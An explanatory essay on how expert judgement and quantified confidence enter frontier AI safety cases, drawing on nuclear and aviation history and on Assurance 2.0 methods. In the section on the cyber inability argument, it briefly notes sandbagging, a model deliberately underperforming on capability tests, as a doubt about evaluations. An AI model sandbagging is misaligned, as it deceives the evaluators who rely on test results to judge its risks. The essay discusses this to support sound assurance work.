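# Expert judgement and quantitative uncertainty in AI safety cases

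## Where expert judgement enters a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs the argument with evidence. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and autonomous vehicles. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on regulation by fixed design rules, which gave a company little reason to examine how its own plant might fail. Safety cases replaced those rules with a burden of proof on the developer. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

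The developer writes the safety case. A reviewer, either a separate team inside the company or an outside auditor, checks it and passes it to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply this practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and some developers now publish risk reports that are close to safety cases in form. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and some critics warn that they create a false sense of assurance.

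A safety case for a frontier model depends on many things that nobody has measured, such as what attackers will do once they have access to the model. For these, the case relies on what experts believe. Identifying where it does so requires breaking an actual argument into its parts.

### The parts of the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the argument that a model poses no serious cyber risk because it lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. Researchers call this an inability argument. (The developer of a model that does have the ability must argue instead that safeguards contain it, or that the model reliably behaves well.) AISI, the British government institute whose staff co-wrote the template, describes it as a proof of concept and says that a full case would also cover organisational matters such as safety culture.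 Inability arguments also have a limited life. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expected developers to need other kinds of argument as models grew more capable. The template still shows well how the reasoning fits together. One branch of it runs, in simplified form:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, even with no safeguards in place.
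3. The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. The model cannot reach the apprentice's level on a set of test tasks about finding such weaknesses.
5. In a particular test set-up, the model scored below that level.

Line 1 is the top-level claim, the conclusion of this case. Line 5 is a leaf claim, a claim at the bottom of the argument that is supported directly by evidence, here the test results. Lines 2 and 3 concern uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, in this case to cause harm.

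Every step down the list swaps a vague claim for one that is easier to check, and every step needs a side-claim, which is a stated reason why the narrower claim is enough. Some side-claims are trivial. A parallel claim to line 2 covers novel attacks, and the side-claim that joins the two to line 1 is that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition. The step from line 3 to line 4 is much harder to justify. The test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system, and the side-claim is that a model that fails at these puzzles would also fail at helping someone attack a power grid. The step from line 4 to line 5 needs the side-claim that the testers got the model to show everything it can do. Goemans and colleagues name two ways this could go wrong. The testers might put too little effort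 into prompts, tools and extra training, or the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. They also need a side-claim that no other important way exists, which they openly leave as an assumption without evidence.

Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical proof, an audit or an expert's opinion. In this template, test results support the leaf claims, while expert opinion mostly supports the side-claims. A reader who follows only the main line of argument may therefore think the case is more empirical than it is.

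A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. Goemans and colleagues list several against their own argument. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly. A hostile state might train the model on a private database of software weaknesses and get more out of the model than the testers did. The developer can reduce the second doubt, but not remove it, by setting the pass mark cautiously low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, that every defeater in a finished case must be either refuted or accepted as a residual doubt. Someone has to decide that the risk from each residual doubt is tolerable.

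The branch on novel attacks is the weakest part of the template. Nobody can list unknown attacks in advance, so Goemans and colleagues support the claim "no risk of novel cyberattacks" with monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this attaches evidence to a claim without an argument connecting them. The objection seems right, because good monitoring is a reason to think that someone will notice an attack, but concluding that the attack will do little damage takes further steps.

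Barrett and colleagues sketched such steps using invented figures. The developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no novel attack in the past has caused more than \$1 billion of losses in the seven days after detection. The seven-day figure holds only if detection, revision and shutdown follow each other without delay, so that becomes a side-claim. A successful drill supports the shutdown step, while evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under real pressure is a defeater to it. The \$1 billion figure depends on another side-claim, that AI-assisted attacks will do no more damage than past attacks did. Writing out the argument helps a reviewer see which claims to doubt, but it adds no evidence for them.

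### Why testing cannot carry a strong claim

An obvious way to avoid relying on opinion would be to test more. The difficulty is arithmetical. Suppose every trial fails independently with the same probability $p$. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

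A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate of no more than about 0.3%. At that rate, a system used a million times would fail about 3,000 times. To support a rate of no more than one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

The classic statements of this limit date from 1993 and concern ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Fixing faults during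 testing and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from one experimental program, and the fitted trend implied that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion and explained why testing and fixing runs into diminishing returns. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times. They also concluded that combining failure data with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and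 knowledge of the program's structure, would help, but nowhere near enough for the strictest requirements.

The targets suggested for AI look very demanding compared with these numbers. One illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues counts a risk as unacceptable if an event with 1,000 or more deaths has a yearly probability of one in ten million or higher. By the 3/n rule, showing through direct observation that this objective is met would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

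All of this assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system will meet, and that a reliability figure holds only for a given environment. In their example, the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

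AI models make this condition hard to meet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that its behaviour changes with the prompt, further training and the surrounding software. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when the model changes. Misuse makes the problem worse because an attacker searches for inputs that work, possibly for weeks, instead of drawing them at random. A failure rate measured on random prompts is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success, however many prompts are tested.

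Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think that black-box methods for AI, such as random testing and red-teaming (having people try to make the system misbehave), "deliver very low confidence". In other industries, engineers overcome the limits of testing by understanding the design. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with test flights as one check among many. They criticise AI safety cases for starting only when the model is finished. A case that covered the model's whole life would have more to draw on, including choices about training data and methods. But AI developers would still mostly lack the detailed understanding of how their system works inside that aircraft engineers have.

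### What the experts have to judge

Someone has to choose which scenarios to test. Goemans and colleagues build each scenario from an attacker, a method and a target, which gives too many combinations to test them all. They advise developers to test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible, but a model with uneven abilities could fail at an easy scenario and still help with a harder one, and governments keep some attack methods secret. Experience in aviation suggests that the choice of scenarios deserves more concern than the checking that follows. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify the system against its specification and safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves. In the Boeing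 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

The relevance of a test is a separate judgement. Even the number in line 5 above depends on it, because no one can tell whether a score is "below the apprentice's level" without knowing how an apprentice scores. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to measure this by having real people attempt the tasks. Study volunteers, however, lack the motives and constraints of real criminals, so the template also allows experts to estimate how well each type of attacker would do. A developer who uses these estimates is comparing the model's measured score with experts' guesses.

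Other judgements are forecasts. A model's users will find better prompts and build better tools around it after release, so Buhl and colleagues include a safety margin in their sketch for one year of expected improvement. Choosing the size of the margin means predicting how inventive a large number of unknown users will be. The case also contains predictions about the developer. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product, even when its own emergency plan calls for withdrawal.

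Experts also judge the weight of the evidence, meaning how much a given result should change anyone's mind. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to ask what the evidence adds to their prior belief and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Barrett and colleagues measure what the evidence adds in two ways, as the difference $P(C \mid E) - P(C)$ or as the logarithm of the ratio $P(C \mid E)/P(C)$, where $P(C)$ is the probability of a claim before the evidence and $P(C \mid E)$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose tests raise one reviewer's confidence that a model could not help an attacker from 90% to 95%, and a colleague's from 40% to 80%. The first reviewer ends up more confident, but the tests added far more to the colleague's confidence, and most of the first reviewer's came from elsewhere. Another round of similar tests would add little. A second piece of evidence adds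 most when it is of a different kind from the first, so that seeing it would be surprising if the claim were false.

The final verdict in a safety case depends on values as well as beliefs about risk. Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable risk" because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably, and they admit that this leaves wide room for interpretation. A number would not have settled what counts as acceptable either. Bloomfield and Rushby treat tolerable risk as a social and political question, and note that people are about 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers. A computer security specialist can estimate how likely an attack is, but has no special authority to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

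### Probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Safety cases can involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is part of the claim, as in "the chance of harm above \$X billion is no more than Z%". The other is confidence, the degree of belief that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby say every case should include both, as judgements of how safe the system is and how sure anyone can be of that assessment. An aviation case might put the probability of failure below one in a billion per hour, with 95% confidence.

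Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny. Her past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in twenty, so she could add that she is 95% confident. The 95% describes her method and reasons, while the forecast itself is that it will be sunny. A developer likewise has some choice about where to express doubt. It can make a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk at all", with low confidence, or a weaker claim that includes a probability, with more confidence.

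An important difference is that the forecaster bases her 95% on a long record of forecasts that came true or failed, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI safety cases. When a reviewer says she is 95% confident in a safety case, the figure is a subjective probability, which expresses her degree of belief and need not match any measured frequency. It still has a clear meaning, because someone who uses such figures well should be wrong roughly one time in twenty when she says 95%.

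Even the 3/n rule involves a subjective probability if its confidence level is read as a degree of belief about a particular system. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule puts the failure rate below 0.3% at a 95% confidence level. Strictly, that level describes the procedure, which gives a true bound at least 95% of the time over many uses. To read it as a 95% degree of belief about this system, one has to say what one believed before the tests. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely then, the resulting belief is almost exactly 95%. A different starting point gives a different result, and the trials do not settle which starting point is right.

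Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and one took a positive view. Some doubted that anyone can reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. Leaving the number out also has drawbacks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each claim as simply true once supported, and they suggest assigning probabilities to the claims and carrying them up through the argument. The chance that a claim is false can be much larger than the risk stated in it. Someone who is 95% confident that the yearly chance of disaster is below one in ten million also believes there is a 5% chance that this claim is false, in which case it puts no limit on the danger.

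The two probabilities roughly correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, as when a coin is about to be tossed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the coin has landed but a hand covers it. In the cyber example, a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed, and that variation is aleatory for practical purposes. Uncertainty about whether the task resembles a real attack is epistemic. Probabilities inside claims often describe chance variation and confidence mostly reflects lack of knowledge, but an estimate of the chance of a single unprecedented event contains a lot of both.

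The distinction helps a developer see which uncertainties more testing would reduce. Another ten thousand runs of the same task suite would give a more precise estimate of the model's success rate on those tasks. Each single run would stay as unpredictable as before, and the doubt about whether the tasks resemble an attack on a power grid would remain.

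## What nuclear and aviation safety learned about judged probabilities

Long before AI developers, nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of events nobody had seen. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, published a study of how much harm a large accident could do, but it had no method for working out how likely one was. Some of the experts it consulted refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be known. Bartel (2016), in the short official history *WASH-1400*, reports that a contractor's 1965 estimates ranged from one catastrophic accident in a hundred million years to one in ten thousand trillion years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Commission did not believe the estimates and never published the study they were meant for.

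### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led the first full attempt, which took more than 50 people three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. Engineers usually call it by its document number, WASH-1400.

The team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a single mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches on what could happen next, such as whether the plant still has power, whether the emergency pumps start, and whether the containment building holds. The probability of a path through the tree is the probability of the mishap multiplied by the probability of each later event on the path, given the events before it. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to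 the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it.

The multiplication is only as accurate as its assumptions about how failures are related. In an invented example, cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one demand in a million. If instead one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a maintenance error that disables both, cooling fails on about one demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The Atomic Energy Commission blamed the absurd figures of 1965 on the difficulty of estimating such failures.

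Rasmussen's team had failure records for many components, some from reactors and many from other industries. Where records were lacking, the team used simplified models, then relied on the judgement of experienced engineers. They estimated that a plant would have about one core melt per 20,000 years of operation, with an uncertainty of a factor of five.

### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the study at once, and in 1977, after a congressional hearing, the NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) defended the use of expert judgement, without which the study could have produced no failure probabilities. They pointed out that racetrack odds are also subjective probabilities, and that over many races they match the results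 remarkably well. The engineers had also judged individual steps, many of a kind they knew, rather than guessing the probability of a core melt directly. Lewis and colleagues expected very large errors only where nobody had any experience, as with a burst reactor pressure vessel.

The racetrack comparison is slightly too favourable to the engineers. Bettors learn the result of each race within minutes, while an engineer who judges the chance of a rare failure may never find out whether she was right.

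The review was much harsher about the stated uncertainty. Its members could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow. They thought a factor of five was too small and did not have time to produce a better one. Their most striking example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the reactor to shut it down. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is $10^{-12}$. If one failure in a hundred is of a kind that affects every rod, it is $10^{-6}$. The team had no evidence for choosing between these models, so it assumed that the truth lay midway between them on a logarithmic scale:

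$$P = \sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The result depended on an expert judgement hidden in the choice of formula, where a reader would not look for it. The effect on the estimate for the larger system was smaller. NRC staff later used an actual case, a shutdown system found not to work during a test in Germany, to estimate a failure probability four to five times higher than the one in WASH-1400.

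Error bounds that are too narrow also distort the average. The team described its results by their medians and mostly assumed lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. If the 95th percentile of such a distribution is $k$ times the median, then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln k}{1.645}$$

With $k = 5$ the mean is 1.6 times the median, and with $k = 20$ it is more than five times the median. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, so a team that gets the median right but the spread wrong will still misestimate that number.

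The reviewers could trace how some judgements affected the results. To estimate early deaths from radiation, the team assumed that a dose of 510 rads would, within 60 days, kill half of the people exposed to it, given careful medical care. Lewis and colleagues found that informed opinion ranged from about 400 rads, which would double the estimated deaths, to about 600, which would halve them. With only minimal care, the number of deaths would roughly triple.

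Most of the public damage came from the Executive Summary. In its press release, the NRC had told the public that people living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of being fatally injured in a reactor accident. Lewis told the Commission that the summary did not summarise the report and that its purpose was to tell the public that reactors were safe. The main text did not clearly separate what the team had measured, modelled or judged, so it did not help readers check the claims. Lewis and colleagues thought this had severely hindered peer review, the only way they knew to establish confidence in such a large calculation.

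In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable. But it kept the method and supported wider use of it. Staff could use the study's estimates to compare accident sequences or designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They could compare nuclear risk with other risks only if they also stated the wide uncertainty. The NRC would now send out copies of the study only with the Lewis report. Many people missed the distinction between the method and the overall risk estimate. One senior official, quoted in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), remembered "a chilling effect on the staff".

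### Did the study anticipate Three Mile Island?

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Supporters of probabilistic methods often say that WASH-1400 had predicted the accident, and they are partly right.

Before the study, regulators had worried mainly about large pipe breaks, which drain a reactor quickly. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error mattered more than people had thought. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape slowly, and operators misled by their instruments made the loss worse. The study had emphasised this type of accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the finding about small leaks and human error, so this emphasis was not read into the study afterwards.

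The study's details match the accident less well. Bartel notes that the team had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turn off pumps they need. The pressurised-water reactor the team studied, at Surry in Virginia, also differed in design from the one at Three Mile Island. According to the American Nuclear Society, Three Mile Island's own safety analysis left out leaks from very small breaks, and the plant behaves very differently with a stuck relief valve than in the small breaks the analysis did cover. A sceptical blog post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, adds that anyone searching a 21-volume report for correct predictions is likely to find some. That is a fair objection to crediting the study with foreseeing the Fukushima disaster because it mentions tidal waves, but it has less force against a main finding that reviewers had singled out before the Three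 Mile Island accident.

The accident is only weak evidence that WASH-1400's overall estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too low. Operating experience at the time was 500 reactor-years according to the blog post, or 1,000 to 1,500 according to a commenter. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one core melt by then was between 2.5% and about 7%. If the true rate was five times higher, at the edge of the study's stated range, the chance was between 12% and 31%. WASH-1400 earned its later reputation by showing which accidents deserved attention. Nobody could have confirmed its headline probability from the operating experience then available.

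### Making expert judgement visible

The NRC repeated the exercise for five plants in NUREG-1150, completed in 1990. A 1987 draft had drawn heavy criticism, partly for its informal handling of expert opinion, so the analysts rebuilt that part. They first chose the questions that mattered most to the results and that data could not settle, such as how a containment building would respond to a molten core. They recruited a panel of specialists for each group of questions, trained them to express beliefs as probabilities, and taught them about the common tendency to be overconfident. The specialists had time to do their own analyses and met to discuss them. Each one then separately gave a full probability distribution and explained the reasons for it in writing. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights and ran the whole risk calculation many times, drawing new values from the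 averaged distributions each time.

This procedure addressed several complaints in the Lewis report. A reader could see which inputs were judgements, who had made them and why, and the procedure carried the uncertainty in each input through to the final result. Bartel reports that the study used more than 15 years of new data and that its results were similar to those of WASH-1400, though they made the plants look somewhat safer. The agreement is reassuring about the earlier estimates, but the new data also contributed to the results, and the comparison does not show how much the panels improved accuracy.

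Good records of each judgement could not resolve large disagreements between experts about earthquakes. NUREG-1150 used two large studies of earthquake hazard, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one by the electricity industry's research institute, that both relied on panels of respected experts. For the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the mean yearly chance of core damage from earthquakes was about 80 in a million using the Livermore hazard estimates and about 3 in a million using the industry's. A single expert on the Livermore panel, whose model predicted unusually strong shaking, had greatly raised that study's average.

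The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out what had gone wrong. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, chaired it. In its 1997 report, the committee concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical. People had mixed up the job of arguing for a theory with the job of judging how likely it is. A scientist who has spent a career defending one theory of ground motion is a good source of arguments for it, but may be a poor judge of how likely the alternatives are.

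The SSHAC process therefore separates the roles. A proponent defends a particular model, while a resource expert supplies data or specialist knowledge without taking a position on the outcome. An evaluator weighs all the models, including ones they dislike, and may have to set aside their own published view. An integrator builds the combined distribution and takes responsibility for it. In the most elaborate version, the integrator also leads a group of evaluators through workshops where they challenge one another. Independent reviewers follow the whole process and can object early enough for changes to be made.

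The committee's goal was a distribution that represented the centre, body and range of the views that the informed technical community would hold if it had conducted the study. This community is hypothetical, and "informed" means that all its members have seen the same data and heard the same arguments. The experts did not have to agree on the answer, so an expert could accept that a distribution represented the field fairly and still think that the truth lay near one end of it. In 2012 the NRC restated the goal as the range of technically defensible interpretations, which moved the emphasis from people's views to the reasons for them.

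None of this shows that the numbers are correct. Earthquakes that occur once in 10,000 years are too rare for experts to improve their judgement by checking estimates against outcomes, and a whole field can share a mistake. But the process makes it harder for one person's opinion, or one analyst's method of averaging, to determine the result unnoticed.

### Nimrod

Open disagreement helps only if someone is trying to find the hazard. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a compartment with no fire protection. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the aircraft to find hazards of this kind, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it the year before.

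Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to document this. BAE Systems had left roughly 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. The company hired as an independent adviser had approved the work without reading the reports.

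One of the judged probabilities was wrong. In the safety case, the Nimrod team rated a fuel leak "improbable", meaning it might happen to one aircraft during the life of the entire fleet. The Royal Air Force's own inquiry found about 40 fuel leaks a year in the maintenance records. Unlike Rasmussen's team, which used judgement because it lacked data, the Nimrod team had the data but did not use it, because its judgement already supported the conclusion everyone expected.

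Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered this change and rejected it. They call the underlying failure "paper safety" and worry that AI safety cases could fall into it. The danger comes from starting the safety case late, which they object to, because by then the developer has a finished model it wants to release. They do not accuse the people writing these cases of wanting to produce rubber stamps. A new name would not remove the danger, but a reviewer who reads the case and is free to reject it might.

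### How far the nuclear analogy reaches

SaferAI, a French non-profit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, argues that AI safety should follow nuclear safety's path. WASH-1400 was flawed, but it stated its assumptions openly enough for critics to challenge them, and decades of criticism turned a poor first attempt into a useful tool. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite nuclear power as a precedent for eliciting numbers from experts when historical data are scarce. They also think numbers make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage does not rise, the model is clearly flawed. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute.

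Nuclear models, however, contain much more than expert opinion. Engineers have counted how often a plant's parts fail, drawings show how the parts connect, and physics limits what happens when they break. Expert judgement fills gaps in a model that rests mostly on other evidence. In a model of AI misuse, judgement supplies most of the probabilities and much of the structure. Splitting the problem into twenty steps then produces twenty opinions, plus another about how the steps fit together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such models are hard to validate because data on realised harm from AI are scarce.

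People, unlike pumps, also respond to one another. Criminals launch more attacks when attacks become profitable, and their targets spend more on defence as losses rise. Analysts of nuclear plants have generally left sabotage out of their probability calculations because they have no good way to estimate how often someone will try it. For AI misuse, the frequency of attempts is one of the main quantities to estimate.

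Nuclear designs also stay the same long enough for records to accumulate. A reactor runs for decades, and similar valves and pumps serve in many plants. Even so, Lewis and colleagues criticised Rasmussen's team for studying two reactors and applying the results to 98 others without estimating the added uncertainty. An AI developer who carries a risk estimate over from last year's model to this year's extrapolates in a similar way, and usually further, because the new model may be able to do things the old one could not.

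The argument from falsifiability is strongest for frequent harms. Losses from fraud or ransomware happen every year, so a prediction that they will grow tenfold could soon be checked. An estimate that an AI model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten for a century without anyone being able to tell. Nuclear regulators have the same problem with whole-plant accidents, but they can check many of the component figures behind the total. AI developers can check some of their inputs, such as how often a safeguard blocks a known type of attack, but far fewer than nuclear regulators can.

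The procedural lessons transfer more easily because they do not depend on failure data. A developer can label each input as measured, modelled or judged, ask its experts for written reasons, and include people who did not build the model in judging its risk. For cases where the data are inadequate, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to map how an accident could unfold and stating the limits of knowledge, "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". A developer who followed that advice for a rare AI catastrophe would publish the paths to harm and any bounds it could defend, but not a single overall probability.

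## How doubts in the parts of an argument combine

A reviewer of a safety case has to combine doubts about its claims, much as a nuclear analyst combines the chances that pumps and valves fail. Any sub-claim or side-claim may be false, and the top-level claim usually depends on all of them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method for this called Assurance 2.0, mainly with conventional systems such as aircraft flight control in mind. Barrett and colleagues later tried it on part of the AI cyber argument.

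### Soundness before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, an argument must pass a logical check before anyone puts a number on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require the argument to be valid, meaning that at every step the sub-claims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them, and sound, meaning that the evidence and the reasons for each step are good. They reject steps in which the sub-claims only make the conclusion likely, because such a step is either a fallacy or lacks a sub-claim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. For example, a list of eliminated hazards supports "the system is safe" only with a side-claim that the list is complete and covers hazards that occur together.

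In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) require an argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers must be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Reviewers don't have to be certain, but an unresolved defeater (a specific reason to doubt a claim) leaves that claim and every claim that depends on it unsupported. Residual doubts can also add up. For example, ten warnings from an automatic code checker that a person has to review might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

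Barrett and colleagues found this stage difficult because accepting a residual doubt requires estimating the risk it carries. If the doubt is that monitoring will miss a new type of cyberattack, the reviewer has to estimate the damage from an attack that nobody can yet describe. They suggest arguing instead that society could withstand such an attack and recover, which would need a separate argument.

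### What the evidence contributes

Next, the reviewer weighs the evidence for each leaf claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use the name "Keynes measure" for the logarithm of $P(C \mid E)/P(C)$, one of the measures described earlier. It is zero if the evidence left her confidence unchanged and positive if the evidence raised it. In natural logarithms, it is 0.05 for the reviewer who went from 90% to 95% and 0.69 for the one who went from 40% to 80%. The measure has a ceiling because no probability exceeds 1. A reviewer who starts at 90% cannot get a result above 0.11, even from conclusive proof.

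Bloomfield and Rushby also use a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good:

$$\text{Good}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

The Good measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, so it does not depend directly on the starting belief. Suppose a test result is six times as likely if the claim is true. It would raise one person's confidence in the claim from 40% to 80% and another's from 90% to about 98%. The Good measure is the same for both, while the Keynes measure is about eight times as large for the first person as for the second. The Good measure is more useful for a developer choosing between tests, and the Keynes measure for finding out how much of a reviewer's final confidence came from the evidence.

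If the evidence is weighty enough, the leaf claim counts as true in the logical argument, and $P(C \mid E)$ enters the calculation of overall confidence.

In conventional engineering, that overall figure can be combined with test results to predict how long a system will run without failing. After $n$ hours of testing without a failure, an engineer who knows nothing else about a system can give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another $n$ hours. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a good argument had already made her 95% confident that the system had no critical faults, she can expect about $10n$ more hours without a critical failure.

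### Two rules for combining confidence

Suppose a claim $C$ rests on sub-claims $S_1$ to $S_n$ and a side-claim $W$, and treat $C$ as true only if all of them are true. If the parts are independent, the confidences multiply:

$$P(C) = P(W) \times P(S_1) \times \dots \times P(S_n)$$

The other rule starts from doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. $C$ fails if at least one part fails. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. So

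$$1 - P(C) \le [1-P(W)] + [1-P(S_1)] + \dots + [1-P(S_n)]$$

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the sum of doubts. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives a lower bound on confidence in $C$.

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to their example from earlier, the claim that a developer can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. With invented figures, they put confidence at 0.6 that monitoring detects an attack within a day, 0.9 that staff revise the safety case within five days after that, and 0.8 that they then shut the model down within a day. Each figure comes with a side-claim about the evidence, such as that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency, and these have confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A last side-claim, that no delay occurs between the steps, has 0.8. The product is

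$$(0.6 \times 0.8) \times (0.9 \times 0.9) \times (0.8 \times 0.7) \times 0.8 \approx 0.17$$

The seven doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting that from 1 gives a negative number, so the lower bound is 0.

To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts under either rule ($0.95^{1/7} = 0.9927$, and $1 - 0.05/7 = 0.9929$). An expert meeting that standard can be wrong on only about one such judgement in 140. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify this much confidence in predictions about future events. The seven parts are also only a small fraction of a full safety case.

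Barrett and colleagues make a slip about the second rule. They present the lower bound as depending on independence and say that the sum is exact when the failures are independent. In fact the bound holds however the failures are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby also state, and the sum is exact when no two failures can happen together. With two parts at 10% doubt each, the chance that at least one fails is 20% if the failures exclude each other, 19% if they are independent, since both parts sometimes fail together, and 10% if they always coincide. The slip does not change any of the numbers that Barrett and colleagues calculated.

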